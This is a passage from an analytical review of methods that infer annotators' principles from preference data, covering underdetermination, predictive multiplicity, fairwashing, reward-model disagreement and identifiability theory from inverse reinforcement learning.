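Reversal uses only the fact that these labels favour the opposite of what GPT-4o prefers. This is easy to detect from the training pairs, because the default judge disagrees with most of their labels. A method that kept the default judge's verdicts if they matched more than half of the training labels, and reversed them otherwise, would score about 72% on both versions of the small dataset without writing any principles. The 39-point gain therefore shows that the list conveyed the overall direction of the preferences, but not that it captured anything more specific about them.

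This comparison is somewhat unfair to written principles, because Findeis and colleagues created the labels by reversal. Most real annotators will agree with GPT-4o on some matters and disagree on others. Someone might share its preference for accuracy but dislike its bulleted lists. A list of written principles could, in theory, adapt to that, but neither the default judge nor its reversal can. The principles also did far better than PairRM, a small preference model that Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training data. PairRM matched only 38% of the reversed labels in the small test and 50% in the large one.

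The lists' effect also depended on the model using them. With the same lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39% of the reversed labels in the small test, compared with 36% without them.

Another reason to give small differences little weight is that the six runs may have shared most of their test pairs, in which case averaging over them does little to reduce sampling error. Findeis and colleagues describe drawing training and test pairs at random for each seed, yet the default judge's score on the original labels varied by only about three points across the runs. Six separate samples of 65 pairs would typically produce a spread of more than ten points.

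### Untested principles and the "opposite persona"

An ablation by Findeis and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the content of the list matters. When they skipped the testing and filtering steps and filled the list with randomly selected candidates, agreement on the small reversed dataset fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, which is worse than chance.

That is still about 14 points above the default judge. The untested principles carry some information because the proposer model wrote them after seeing the reversed choices. Testing and filtering added about 26 more points, although the runs with untested principles varied widely (a standard deviation of 11 points). The judge and the format of the list stayed the same, so the choice of principles changed the verdicts.

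It is less clear how. The selected principles may have applied to more pairs and picked the right response in them. Findeis and colleagues suggest another mechanism when discussing a different ablation, in which they left near-duplicate principles in the list. Agreement on the reversed labels rose from 66.4% to 70.0%, even though the duplicates took up space that other principles could have used. They suggest that repetition makes the model more likely to follow principles that conflict with its usual preferences. A few such principles may even be enough to bring out an "opposite persona", in which the model also goes against those preferences on pairs that no principle covers.

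Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *c* be the share of pairs that the principles cover, *a* the agreement on those pairs and *g* the agreement on the rest. Total agreement is then

$$c \times a + (1 - c) \times g$$

Suppose a list of principles covers 40% of the pairs and is right on 75% of those, which contributes 30 percentage points to total agreement with the reversed labels. With the same list and the same accuracy, the total still depends on how the judge handles the remaining pairs. If it picks at random, the total is 60%. If it falls back on its usual preferences, which match 27% of the labels, the total is 46%. If it adopts the opposite persona and matches 73%, the total is 74%.

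The judge's instructions are to choose at random on pairs that no principle covers, but Findeis and colleagues write that the same prompt relies on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the list. For the Chatbot Arena users and PRISM groups, they used a stricter version that forbids the model to follow its own opinion.

The printed lists fit the persona hypothesis. The best and median lists for the reversed labels both include "select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", which is contrary to what a chatbot normally prefers. The worst list has milder entries, such as a preference for responses that change the meaning slightly or use more technical language. But three lists are weak evidence, and the milder principles may have described the labels less well.

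A direct test would use only pairs where, according to the reader model, no principle applies. On those pairs, agreement with the reversed labels would be around 50% if the judge follows its instructions, and well above 50% if it has adopted an opposite persona. Findeis and colleagues do not appear to report this breakdown.

The same problem affects scores on the original labels, except that the judge's own preferences raise those scores instead of lowering them. A list of principles that covered 10% of the pairs and did no better than chance on them would still score about 70% if the default judge's preferences decided the rest. The recovered principles scored slightly less.

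### How much to credit to the text

Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own unstated policy. Across their 18 combinations of datasets and models, a judge model reached 64.5% on held-out pairs, and a majority vote over the same principles reached 60.7%. A majority vote adds no preferences of its own, so its 10.7 points above chance must come from the principles as the reader model applied them. The agreement score doesn't show whether the judge's extra 3.8 points come from weighing the principles better or from using unlisted criteria. Their comparison also doesn't include a judge without the principles, so it doesn't show how much of the 64.5% the judge would have reached without them.

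The fairest estimate of what the principles contribute is the difference between scores on the same held-out pairs with and without them. By this measure, the AlpacaEval principles contributed nothing detectable on the original labels and 39 points on the reversed ones. Those 39 points are the effect of the whole list, and most of them could come from its general direction.

Attributing the agreement to the specific principles would require comparing the list with a much cruder instruction, such as "select the response that most people would like less". Findeis and colleagues did not report such a control, but the reversed default judge is a reasonable substitute. The recovered principles scored about six points below it on the small test set and about five on the large one, so these experiments give no reason to attribute any of the agreement to the content of the individual principles.

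## Different principle sets that fit the same choices

In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, annotators also write down why they preferred a response. In one pair, the user's whole message is "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first response, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the second, it offers to help, names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

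*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) uses this pair to argue for Grounded Constitutional AI, the paper's variant of Inverse Constitutional AI that also draws on annotators' written reasons. The annotator chose the second response because of tone, writing that the first seemed "a little snarky" and that the request for English came across as dismissive. The second response is also more detailed, so a proposer model that suggested "select the more detailed response" would reproduce the choice but miss the stated reason.

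Other pairs, in which the friendlier response is less detailed, would distinguish the two principles. If the dataset contains few of them, both principles will score well, and the choices will provide no basis for preferring one over the other. This is called underdetermination, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well.

Noise and vague wording are separate problems. A tired or undecided annotator might choose differently on another day, and asking her again, or asking more people, averages this out. Repetition would not help with the glooben pair, because an annotator who objects to dismissiveness and one who likes detail would both choose the second response every time. Vague wording lets models read the same principle differently. One might take "Select the response with the better tone" to mean warmth and another formality, and clearer wording would fix this. But "more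 detailed" and "less dismissive" are both fairly clear, and they still fit the same choice.

More preference pairs of the right kind can settle many of these cases, but work on inverse reinforcement learning shows that some competing explanations would fit even an unlimited number of choices.

### How little equal scores imply

Two principle sets that each match 66% of the recorded choices need not agree with each other on most pairs. Each set fails to match the recorded choice on 34% of the pairs. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the sets disagree exactly where one matches the recorded choice and the other does not. How often they disagree therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as these three cases with 100 pairs show.

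| Mistakes of the two sets | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 66 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Unrelated | 44 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 56 |
| No overlap | 32 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 |

In general, if the sets are wrong on shares *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> of the pairs, and both are wrong on a share *b*, they give the same verdict on

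$$1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2b$$

of the pairs. With *b* = 0, this gives the minimum of 32%. The minimum rises quickly with accuracy. Two sets that each match 95% of the choices must agree with each other on at least 90% of the pairs. At the scores that principle sets usually reach on human data, the guarantee is almost worthless.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a version of this bound for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. They also give an example that reaches the bound without any noise. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, and the correct label is "positive" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off) can express that rule. The best four each get a different quarter of the cases wrong, so all four are 75% accurate and any two disagree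 on half the cases. Testing them on new cases of the same kind wouldn't show that one is better, because they would all score 75% again.

The agreement scores of two principle sets can't differ by more than the share of pairs on which their verdicts differ, because a pair on which they give the same verdict adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose the coverage filter let through a principle about dangerous medical advice that changes the verdict on 1% of pairs. Agreement could rise by at most one percentage point, or four pairs in a test set of 400, which could easily happen by chance.

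### Two lists for PRISM

Two lists of principles can match annotators' choices about equally well and still give readers quite different pictures of the annotators. Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on PRISM twice, once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o-mini. On 400 test pairs, the judge model matched 65.7% of the choices with DeepSeek's list and 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini's, a difference of about one pair. Clifford and colleagues describe DeepSeek's list as emphasising interpersonal and narrative qualities, such as understanding the user's concern or embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's list leans towards practical framing, with principles about cashflow advice and regular maintenance.

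Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of runs because the scores matched, so the pair shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The two lists also differ less in theme than the paper's description suggests. The paper prints the first ten of the 30 principles in each list, and both excerpts include requests for more detail and some mention of relationships.

Two sets of principles can be worded differently and still give the same verdicts. Clifford and colleagues do not report how often the two sets picked the same response. Many of the principles are too narrow to have much effect. In each of the six PRISM runs, the typical principle applied to fewer than 8% of the training pairs. The judge model probably decided many of the remaining pairs by its own preferences. If so, the scores could match even if the lists contributed little. With a majority vote, which adds no such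 preferences, the scores were 65.2% and 60.8%. Because these scores are 4.4 points apart, the verdicts must differ on at least 4% of the pairs, and they could differ on many more.

The two runs also used different models at every step, which may be why the lists differ. A less prominent comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. Clifford and colleagues selected from the same candidate principles using both their own method, which suits majority voting, and the usual ranking. Averaged over datasets and models, the judge model scored 64.5% with the lists from their method and 64.1% with those from the ranking.

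In the paper's AlpacaEval example, only three of the first ten principles appear in both lists. Ranking produced a list dominated by principles that favour detail, such as elaborate descriptions, detailed justification and detailed steps. The other list includes principles about bullet points, hashtags, character development and mood. The models and the candidates were the same for both lists, so changing the selection method was enough to change what the annotators seem to care about.

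### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians have long known this problem, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to Marx and colleagues, Breiman argued that several models may fit a dataset about equally well but imply different explanations of how the data arose. An analyst should then not draw conclusions from any one explanation, at least until it is clear that no rivals exist. Findeis and colleagues cite Breiman when they acknowledge that several principle sets may explain the same choices.

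Breiman was concerned with conflicting explanations, which can arise even when models make identical predictions. Marx and colleagues study conflicting predictions as well, which they call predictive multiplicity. They measure it in two ways. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if one replaced the best model with another of nearly equal accuracy. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one such model's prediction differs from the best model's.

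They computed both for linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested, using 5,380 records published by ProPublica. The best classifier was wrong about 33% of the time, similar to the principle sets above. Another classifier, less than one percentage point worse, reversed 17% of the best classifier's predictions. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within one percentage point of the best gave a different prediction from the best one.

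Marx and colleagues found these worst cases by searching for the rivals that disagreed most. When they instead fitted 1,100 classifiers in an ordinary way, the discrepancy was only 7% and the ambiguity 10%. This suggests that running the principle-recovery algorithm a few times and comparing the lists will understate the number of rivals.

A proper search should be feasible for sets that use a majority vote. The algorithm has already stored every principle's vote on every pair, so a program could look through the sets that score within a point of the best one for the set that disagrees with it most. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues report such a search. A one-point margin would also be strict for this data. If two sets disagree on 30% of 400 test pairs, chance alone can easily put their scores five points apart, so a set that scores a few points lower is still a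 plausible alternative.

### Reward models trained on the same choices

Reward models, which developers train to predict annotators' choices, don't produce written principles, but researchers can train many of them on the same choices and see where their predictions differ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch at each of several sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order and choice of its training text. The researchers then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. On held-out preference pairs about summaries and chatbot answers, the 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. Those accuracies gave almost no sign of how much the reward models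 would disagree when picking the best of 16 new responses. Two reward models built on different language models picked different winners more than half the time. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because a small difference in scores can change the winner among 16 responses of similar quality.

The starting models in that experiment were small and nearly identical. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two newer families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. They then scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based model did, and the Gemma-based model ranked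 words about love and relationships higher. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any preference training.

The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, as one would expect if a shortage of data is part of the problem. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 pairs.

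One-word answers to a grand question are unlike most of what annotators compare, so the annotators' choices probably provide little evidence about them, and each model relies on what it learned before training on those choices. But questions about people's values often call for such answers. Although both models learned from the same people's choices, an analyst might conclude from the Gemma-based model that the annotators value love most, and from the Llama-based model that they value freedom most.

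### Choosing a flattering explanation

If many explanations fit, someone can pick the one they like. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company could do this. In the paper's scenario, people sue over decisions made by a secret, unfair model, and the company must explain those decisions. It could search for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the decisions but treats the groups more equally than the real model does, then present that list as the explanation.

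To test the idea, they trained unfair models on two datasets and used an algorithm to generate 50 rule lists in each run. The algorithm penalised length, unfairness and mismatches with the model's decisions. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. They then chose the list that matched the most decisions among those that at least halved this gap.

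| Prediction task | Decisions the chosen rules reproduce | Gap in the real model | Gap in the chosen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (groups by gender) | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| Reoffending within two years (groups by race) | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

The rules also hid gender's influence from an auditing tool, which ranked gender as the second most important feature in the real income model but the least important in the rules.

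A company could do the same with a preference dataset. Suppose flattery decides 8% of the choices in its data. Leaving flattery off the list lowers agreement by at most eight points, and by less if "select the warmer response" favors many of the same responses. The company could run the algorithm 50 times with different seeds and publish the best list that doesn't mention flattery. That list would be short and readable, and its reported agreement score would be accurate.

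Testing on held-out pairs might not expose a misleading principle set. In the 2019 experiments, the chosen rules did slightly worse on people outside the group they were meant to explain, which offered some hope of detection. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also fit new cases, and concluded that detecting them will be difficult in practice. In the flattery example, warmth would keep predicting choices as long as flattering responses tend to be warm.

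Researchers can report selectively without bad intentions. A researcher who sees several lists will find some more sensible than others, and a sensible list makes a better figure. Findeis and colleagues say they chose the lists in their figures for illustration, and they also print the best, median and worst lists for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Publishing the lists from every run, with their scores, would show whether an attractive principle appears in most of them or only once. Marx and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers working on classifiers report multiplicity as routinely as test error.

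### Preferring shorter or more general sets

Among principle sets that fit equally well, one could choose the simplest, as scientists often do with competing theories. That might be the shortest set, or the one whose principles apply most widely. A fixed rule would at least limit cherry-picking, and simpler sets are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

However, the rule does not reliably identify the annotator's reason. "Select the more detailed response" is as short as "select the less dismissive response", and it applies to nearly every pair, while most pairs contain nothing dismissive. Favoring the more general principle would therefore lead to the one about detail, which is wrong for the glooben pair. It would also lead to "select the longer response" for the annotator who wants thoroughness but judges it by length.

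Choosing by simplicity often leaves ties as well. The four classifiers in the example from Marx and colleagues are about equally simple. On the rearrest data, they instead broke ties by how similar each classifier's accuracy was across ethnic groups, but 102 classifiers were still within one percentage point of the best on that criterion. Aïvodji and colleagues penalized length in their search, and it still produced misleading rules.

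Results from Clifford and colleagues show that test scores are a weak indicator of how general the principles are. In their refined algorithm, a language model rewrites weak principles to apply more widely and make fewer mistakes. On PRISM, the typical principle then applied to between 15% and 78% of the training pairs, depending on the run, compared with under 8% before. Yet the judge model's average score on test pairs hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.8%. With a majority vote, the average rose from 63.5% to 66.6%, so broader principles do help when nothing else can decide the pairs that the principles don't cover.

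The rewritten principles also tend to be longer, because many gain exceptions. One AlpacaEval principle favours concrete examples "unless the request is hypothetical, imaginative, or emphasizes simplicity". Brevity and generality can therefore conflict, and someone has to decide which matters more. Clifford and colleagues found no natural size for a set either. For the refined principles, majority-vote scores improved only marginally beyond 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena they fell. This is a reason to stop at about that size, but it doesn't determine which principles to include.

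Finding what the rival sets share is more informative than choosing one of them. The AlpacaEval lists drawn from the same candidates share three principles, which favour specific and professional language, specific examples of benefits, and a conclusive ending. These three depend less on the selection method than the other seven in each list. But a principle can also recur because it stands in for the same unstated reason each time, as detail might stand in for friendliness.

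## What inverse reinforcement learning says about recovering goals from choices

Statisticians call an explanation *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. The most developed theory of identifiability for goals and preferences comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what someone wants from what they do.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

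In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a computer learns to act to maximize the total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of a person, animal or program (the "agent") and looks for the reward function behind it. Researchers describe the behaviour as a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation.

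The main obstacle is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a cyclist takes the river path to work every day, although the main road is shorter. She might value the scenery, the quiet or the clean air, and a reward function for any of these could make the river path her best route.

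A reward function that gives zero to everything also fits, because every route then earns the same total and the river path is as good as any other. The same is true of any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, notes that zero everywhere is always a possible solution.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but they offered it as a heuristic, and there is no particular reason to think the reward it selects is the true one. If the cyclist only slightly prefers the river path, the rule will still assign her a strong preference for it.

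Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that knowing an agent's true preferences is necessary for understanding its motives but not for copying its behaviour.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and let *g*(*R*) be whatever we want to work out from it. Two reward functions that produce the same data belong to the same class, and no amount of that data can separate them. The ambiguity is harmless if all members of a class give the same answer:

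$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

For the cyclist, *f* gives her daily route. If *g* is her route tomorrow, the ambiguity does no harm, because a love of scenery and a love of quiet would lead her to take the same route. The ambiguity matters if *g* is her route on a day when a brass band is playing by the river, because the two motives would then lead her to take different routes.

The same test applies to recovered principles. If the goal is to state the annotator's reasons, *g* must have different outputs for any two sets of principles that correspond to different reasons, so almost no ambiguity is harmless.

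Skalse and colleagues work out the classes for many kinds of data, including comparisons in which a person sees two sequences of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot, and picks the better one. They consider a person who makes mistakes at random, more often when the two sequences are close in value. If *G* is the total reward of a sequence, the probability that this person prefers sequence 2 is

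$$P(2 \succ 1) = \frac{e^{\beta G(2)}}{e^{\beta G(1)} + e^{\beta G(2)}}$$

where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. If the person compares every possible pair of sequences over and over, including very short ones, the frequencies determine the reward of everything that can happen. If the person compares only complete sequences from the starting point onwards, some freedom remains, because reward can move from one step to another without changing how the totals compare.

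A person who never makes mistakes provides less information about rewards than one who sometimes does. Suppose one pair of sequences differs by 1 in total reward and another pair by 3. With *β* = 1, the error-prone person picks the better sequence 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second, which shows that the second gap is larger. A person who never makes mistakes picks the better sequence every time in both pairs, so their choices show which sequence is better but not by how much.

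Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy in the environment they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. But a person who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices never show whether the agent should gamble.

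Chatbots face a similar decision when they are unsure of an answer. Two annotators might both rank a correct guess above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong guess. If "I don't know" is worth 0 to both and a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess might be worth −1 to one and −10 to the other. The first would want the chatbot to guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and the second only above 91%. If neither makes mistakes, they make identical choices, so any principles recovered from those choices are identical too.

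In theory, mistakes would distinguish the two cases, but they may be too rare to do so in practice. In the gambling example with *β* = 1, an error-prone person would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of mistakes would not reveal the distances.

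### Preference pairs

As Knox and colleagues note, the best-known work on training language models from human preferences treats each response as a single step. The formula above then becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. For a prompt *x* and responses *a* and *b*, and with *β* set to 1, the probability that the annotator chooses *a* is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}$$

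Only the difference between the two rewards appears. If *p* is the share of annotators' choices that go to *a*, rearranging gives

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, if *p* is 73%, the difference is 1. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. More generally, take any function *h* of the prompt and define a new reward *r*′(*x*,*y*) = *r*(*x*,*y*) + *h*(*x*). Then

$$r'(x,a) - r'(x,b) = r(x,a) + h(x) - r(x,b) - h(x) = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

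so *r*′ predicts exactly the same choices as *r*. Since *h* can take a different value for every prompt, the data leave one number per prompt completely free.

This isn't a problem if a developer uses the reward only to pick the best response to a given prompt, but it matters if the developer wants to know which topics the chatbot handles worst. Two excellent answers to a maths question and two terrible answers to a legal question can lead to the same record of choices.

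In tasks with several steps, a similar shift can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that receives −1 for each step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but the agent now receives +1 per step, so it maximizes its reward by never reaching the destination.

The same cancellation applies to principles, so a quality shared by both responses has no effect on the choice. Suppose an annotator cares most that a chatbot never reveals personal information, and no response in the dataset reveals any. Her choices will then depend on lesser concerns, such as tone. An algorithm might recover "select the warmer response", and a reader might take warmth to be her top priority. More pairs from the same chatbots would not correct this, because those responses would not differ on privacy either.

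Under the Bradley-Terry model, we also can't tell how strong an annotator's preferences are unless we know how often the annotator makes mistakes. The choices depend on the difference in reward multiplied by *β*, which reflects how carefully the annotator chooses. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore make the same choices as someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

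### From rewards to principles

A principle set resembles a reward function made up of several parts. The simplest version is a weighted sum of features, where each feature *φ* measures one quality of a response and each weight *w* is how much the annotator cares about it:

$$r(x,y) = w_1\varphi_1(x,y) + w_2\varphi_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K\varphi_K(x,y)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

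$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1\Delta\varphi_1 + w_2\Delta\varphi_2 + \dots + w_K\Delta\varphi_K$$

where Δ*φ* is the difference between the two responses on that feature. The choices therefore depend on the weights only through this sum of products. If two features always change together, many combinations of weights give the same sum.

Take two features, the number of points a response covers and its length in hundreds of words. Suppose that in every pair in the dataset, each extra point comes with exactly 100 more words. The two differences are then always equal, say to *d*, and the sum is (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>) × *d*. Any two weights that add up to 1 will predict the same choices. The table shows four hypothetical annotators of this kind and how often each would choose the first response in a pair.

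| What the annotator values | Weight on points | Weight on length | 1 more point, 100 more words | 2 more points, 200 more words | 1 more point, same length | Same points, 200 more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Length only | 0 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 73% |
| Points, but dislikes length | 2 | −1 | 73% | 88% | 88% | 12% |

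The dataset contains only pairs like those in the two columns where points and words increase together, and on those pairs the annotators' choices are indistinguishable. They disagree on the pairs in the last two columns. When a response contains 200 words of padding, one annotator picks it 88% of the time and another 12%.

The annotator who dislikes length is the most troubling case. She is more likely to choose the longer response in every pair in the dataset, so "select the longer response" would reproduce her choices as well as any principle could. It would also receive the same votes as "select the response that covers more points", and so the same coverage, accuracy and score in Inverse Constitutional AI's filter. If the algorithm kept the principle about length, its list would contain the opposite of her view.

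With more features, the same reasoning applies to any change in the weights that cancels out in every pair. The choices determine a unique set of weights only if the feature differences vary in as many independent directions as there are features, so a list of 30 principles would need 30 such directions.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so unlimited data would usually determine the weights if the list contained the right features. But strong correlations increase the amount of data needed. As a rough guide from ordinary regression, a correlation of *ρ* between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − *ρ*²). At a correlation of 0.9, an analyst needs about five times as many pairs for the same precision as with uncorrelated features, and at 0.99 about fifty times as many.

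Inverse Constitutional AI does not estimate weights. Every principle counts equally in a majority vote, so the ambiguity affects which principles are included, while the weights are hidden if a judge model applies the principles.

### How varied situations narrow the possibilities

Different kinds of data can distinguish the four annotators, even though more of the same kind can't. Two results from inverse reinforcement learning show how much this variety helps.

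Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the tasks. They assume that a person brings the same private values, such as safety or courtesy when driving, to every task, and that each task adds a known reward. The learner sets this added reward, observes what the person does, and adjusts the reward for the next task.

In their construction, the person can stay in the current situation or move to a reference situation worth zero. Suppose the private value of staying is between −1 and 1. In the first task, the learner adds nothing to that value. If the person stays, the value is at least zero, so in the next task the learner adds −0.5 to test whether it is above 0.5. Each task halves the range, and after seven tasks the learner knows the value to within 0.01. The procedure works for all situations at once, so seven tasks are enough for any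 number of situations.

The person in this setup makes no mistakes, so choices between fixed outcomes would reveal only the order of their preferences. The known added reward provides a scale for measuring how strong those preferences are. A researcher could do something similar with preference pairs by testing how many extra words an annotator will accept for one more point. The annotator in the table who dislikes length would switch at 200 words, while the one who cares only about points would never switch. This would measure how much an annotator dislikes length relative to how much they value points, provided the researcher can change one quality without changing others.

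Amin and colleagues also study tasks that the learner does not choose. If the same task keeps recurring, the ambiguity about the person's values remains, but the learner can simply copy what the person did. They give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) serious mistakes on any sequence of tasks, where *d* is the number of unknown values and *ε* is the loss tolerated per task. The learner can do well on familiar tasks without identifying the person's values. By the same logic, more pairs from the same chatbots and similar prompts may improve predictions for such pairs without making the annotator's reasons any clearer.

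Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask what an observer can learn without designing the tasks. Their agent chooses somewhat randomly, in a way the observer understands, and the observer knows exactly how often it takes each action in each situation. In a single environment, this still leaves a great deal open. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for the total future reward the agent expects from each situation *s*. The following reward function will then produce the observed behaviour:

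$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here *π* is the probability of each action, *λ* is how random the agent's choices are, *γ* is how much weight the agent gives to the future, and *T* is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*′. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The behaviour supplies three independent probabilities per situation, or 30 in total, which leaves ten numbers free.

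An action can be attractive because of what it brings immediately or because of where it leads. To separate the two, the observer can compare agents who share a reward function but act in environments where actions lead to different outcomes, or who give different weight to the future. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two cases differ enough, the reward function is unique except for an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in their setting. They give an exact condition for how much the cases must differ, and add that when it is barely met, small errors in the estimated probabilities can still cause large errors in the reward.

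A preference pair has no later steps, so an annotator's choices do not mix present and future reward in this way. But a second source of responses can play the role of the second environment. Suppose one chatbot adds 100 words for each additional point and another adds only 20. An annotator compares pairs of responses from each chatbot, and in every pair one response covers one more point than the other. If she picks the fuller response 73% of the time with the first chatbot and 86% with the second, the Bradley-Terry model gives two equations:

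$$w_1 + w_2 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 = 1.8$$

The only solution is *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1, so she values points and dislikes length. Responses from either chatbot alone would not have shown this. The calculation assumes her weights are the same for both chatbots, as Cao and colleagues assume the same reward function in both environments.

These results suggest that a researcher who wants to learn annotators' reasons should collect pairs in which qualities that usually occur together do not. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for inverse reinforcement learning. Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, but most kinds seem to leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so data from several environments are more promising.

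### Where the analogy breaks down

In preference data, as in inverse reinforcement learning, qualities that both options share cancel out of the comparison, and features that vary together are hard to separate. Other parts of inverse reinforcement learning theory are harder to apply because a recovered principle is a sentence rather than a number.

The derivations treat the features as given. Thoroughness, unlike word count, has no agreed measure, so the reader model's judgement has to serve as the feature. Even perfectly designed pairs would therefore show only how much weight the annotator's choices give to thoroughness as the reader model judges it. The theorems also don't account for inconsistency in the reader model's votes.

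Inverse Constitutional AI also searches a narrower set of answers than inverse reinforcement learning, which usually considers every reward function of a given form, including absurd ones such as zero everywhere. It considers only short sentences that a proposer model generates as plausible explanations. This excludes many absurd candidates but can also exclude the annotator's actual reason. If that reason takes more than ten words to express, or the model never proposes it, the method cannot recover it, however much data it has.

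A reward function also doesn't specify the reasons behind it. Amin and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in every task, and call the remaining difference "merely representational". But annotators can agree on every verdict for different reasons, just as the moral theories Parfit compared can give different reasons for the same verdicts. One annotator might value thorough answers because they help her learn, and another because she thinks they show respect for the person asking, yet both could assign the same reward to every response.

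Most of the theorems also assume that we know how choices depend on rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice rates of 73% and 95% correspond to differences in reward of 1 and 3. If the annotator's errors instead follow a bell curve, the second difference is about 2.7 times the first, rather than 3 times. That change is small, but a wrong assumption about how people value future rewards is more serious. Many psychological studies suggest that people's impatience for rewards doesn't follow the exponential formula that most of this work assumes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that behaviour alone is then generally not enough to identify the policy that would be best for the person.

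An annotator who judges a single response does not have to weigh delayed rewards, so that result may matter little for preference pairs. But Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of human choice will be entirely correct, so the general difficulty remains. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, so it counts a systematic mistake, such as judging thoroughness by length, as a preference.

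## Separating annotators' values from their mistakes and from each other

Suppose a researcher adds 200 words of filler to some responses, and an annotator picks the padded version 73% of the time. Length affects her choices. She may enjoy long answers, in which case she values length. She may want thorough answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness, which is a mistake here. Or she may skim, because the job pays per comparison, and pick whichever response looks more substantial.

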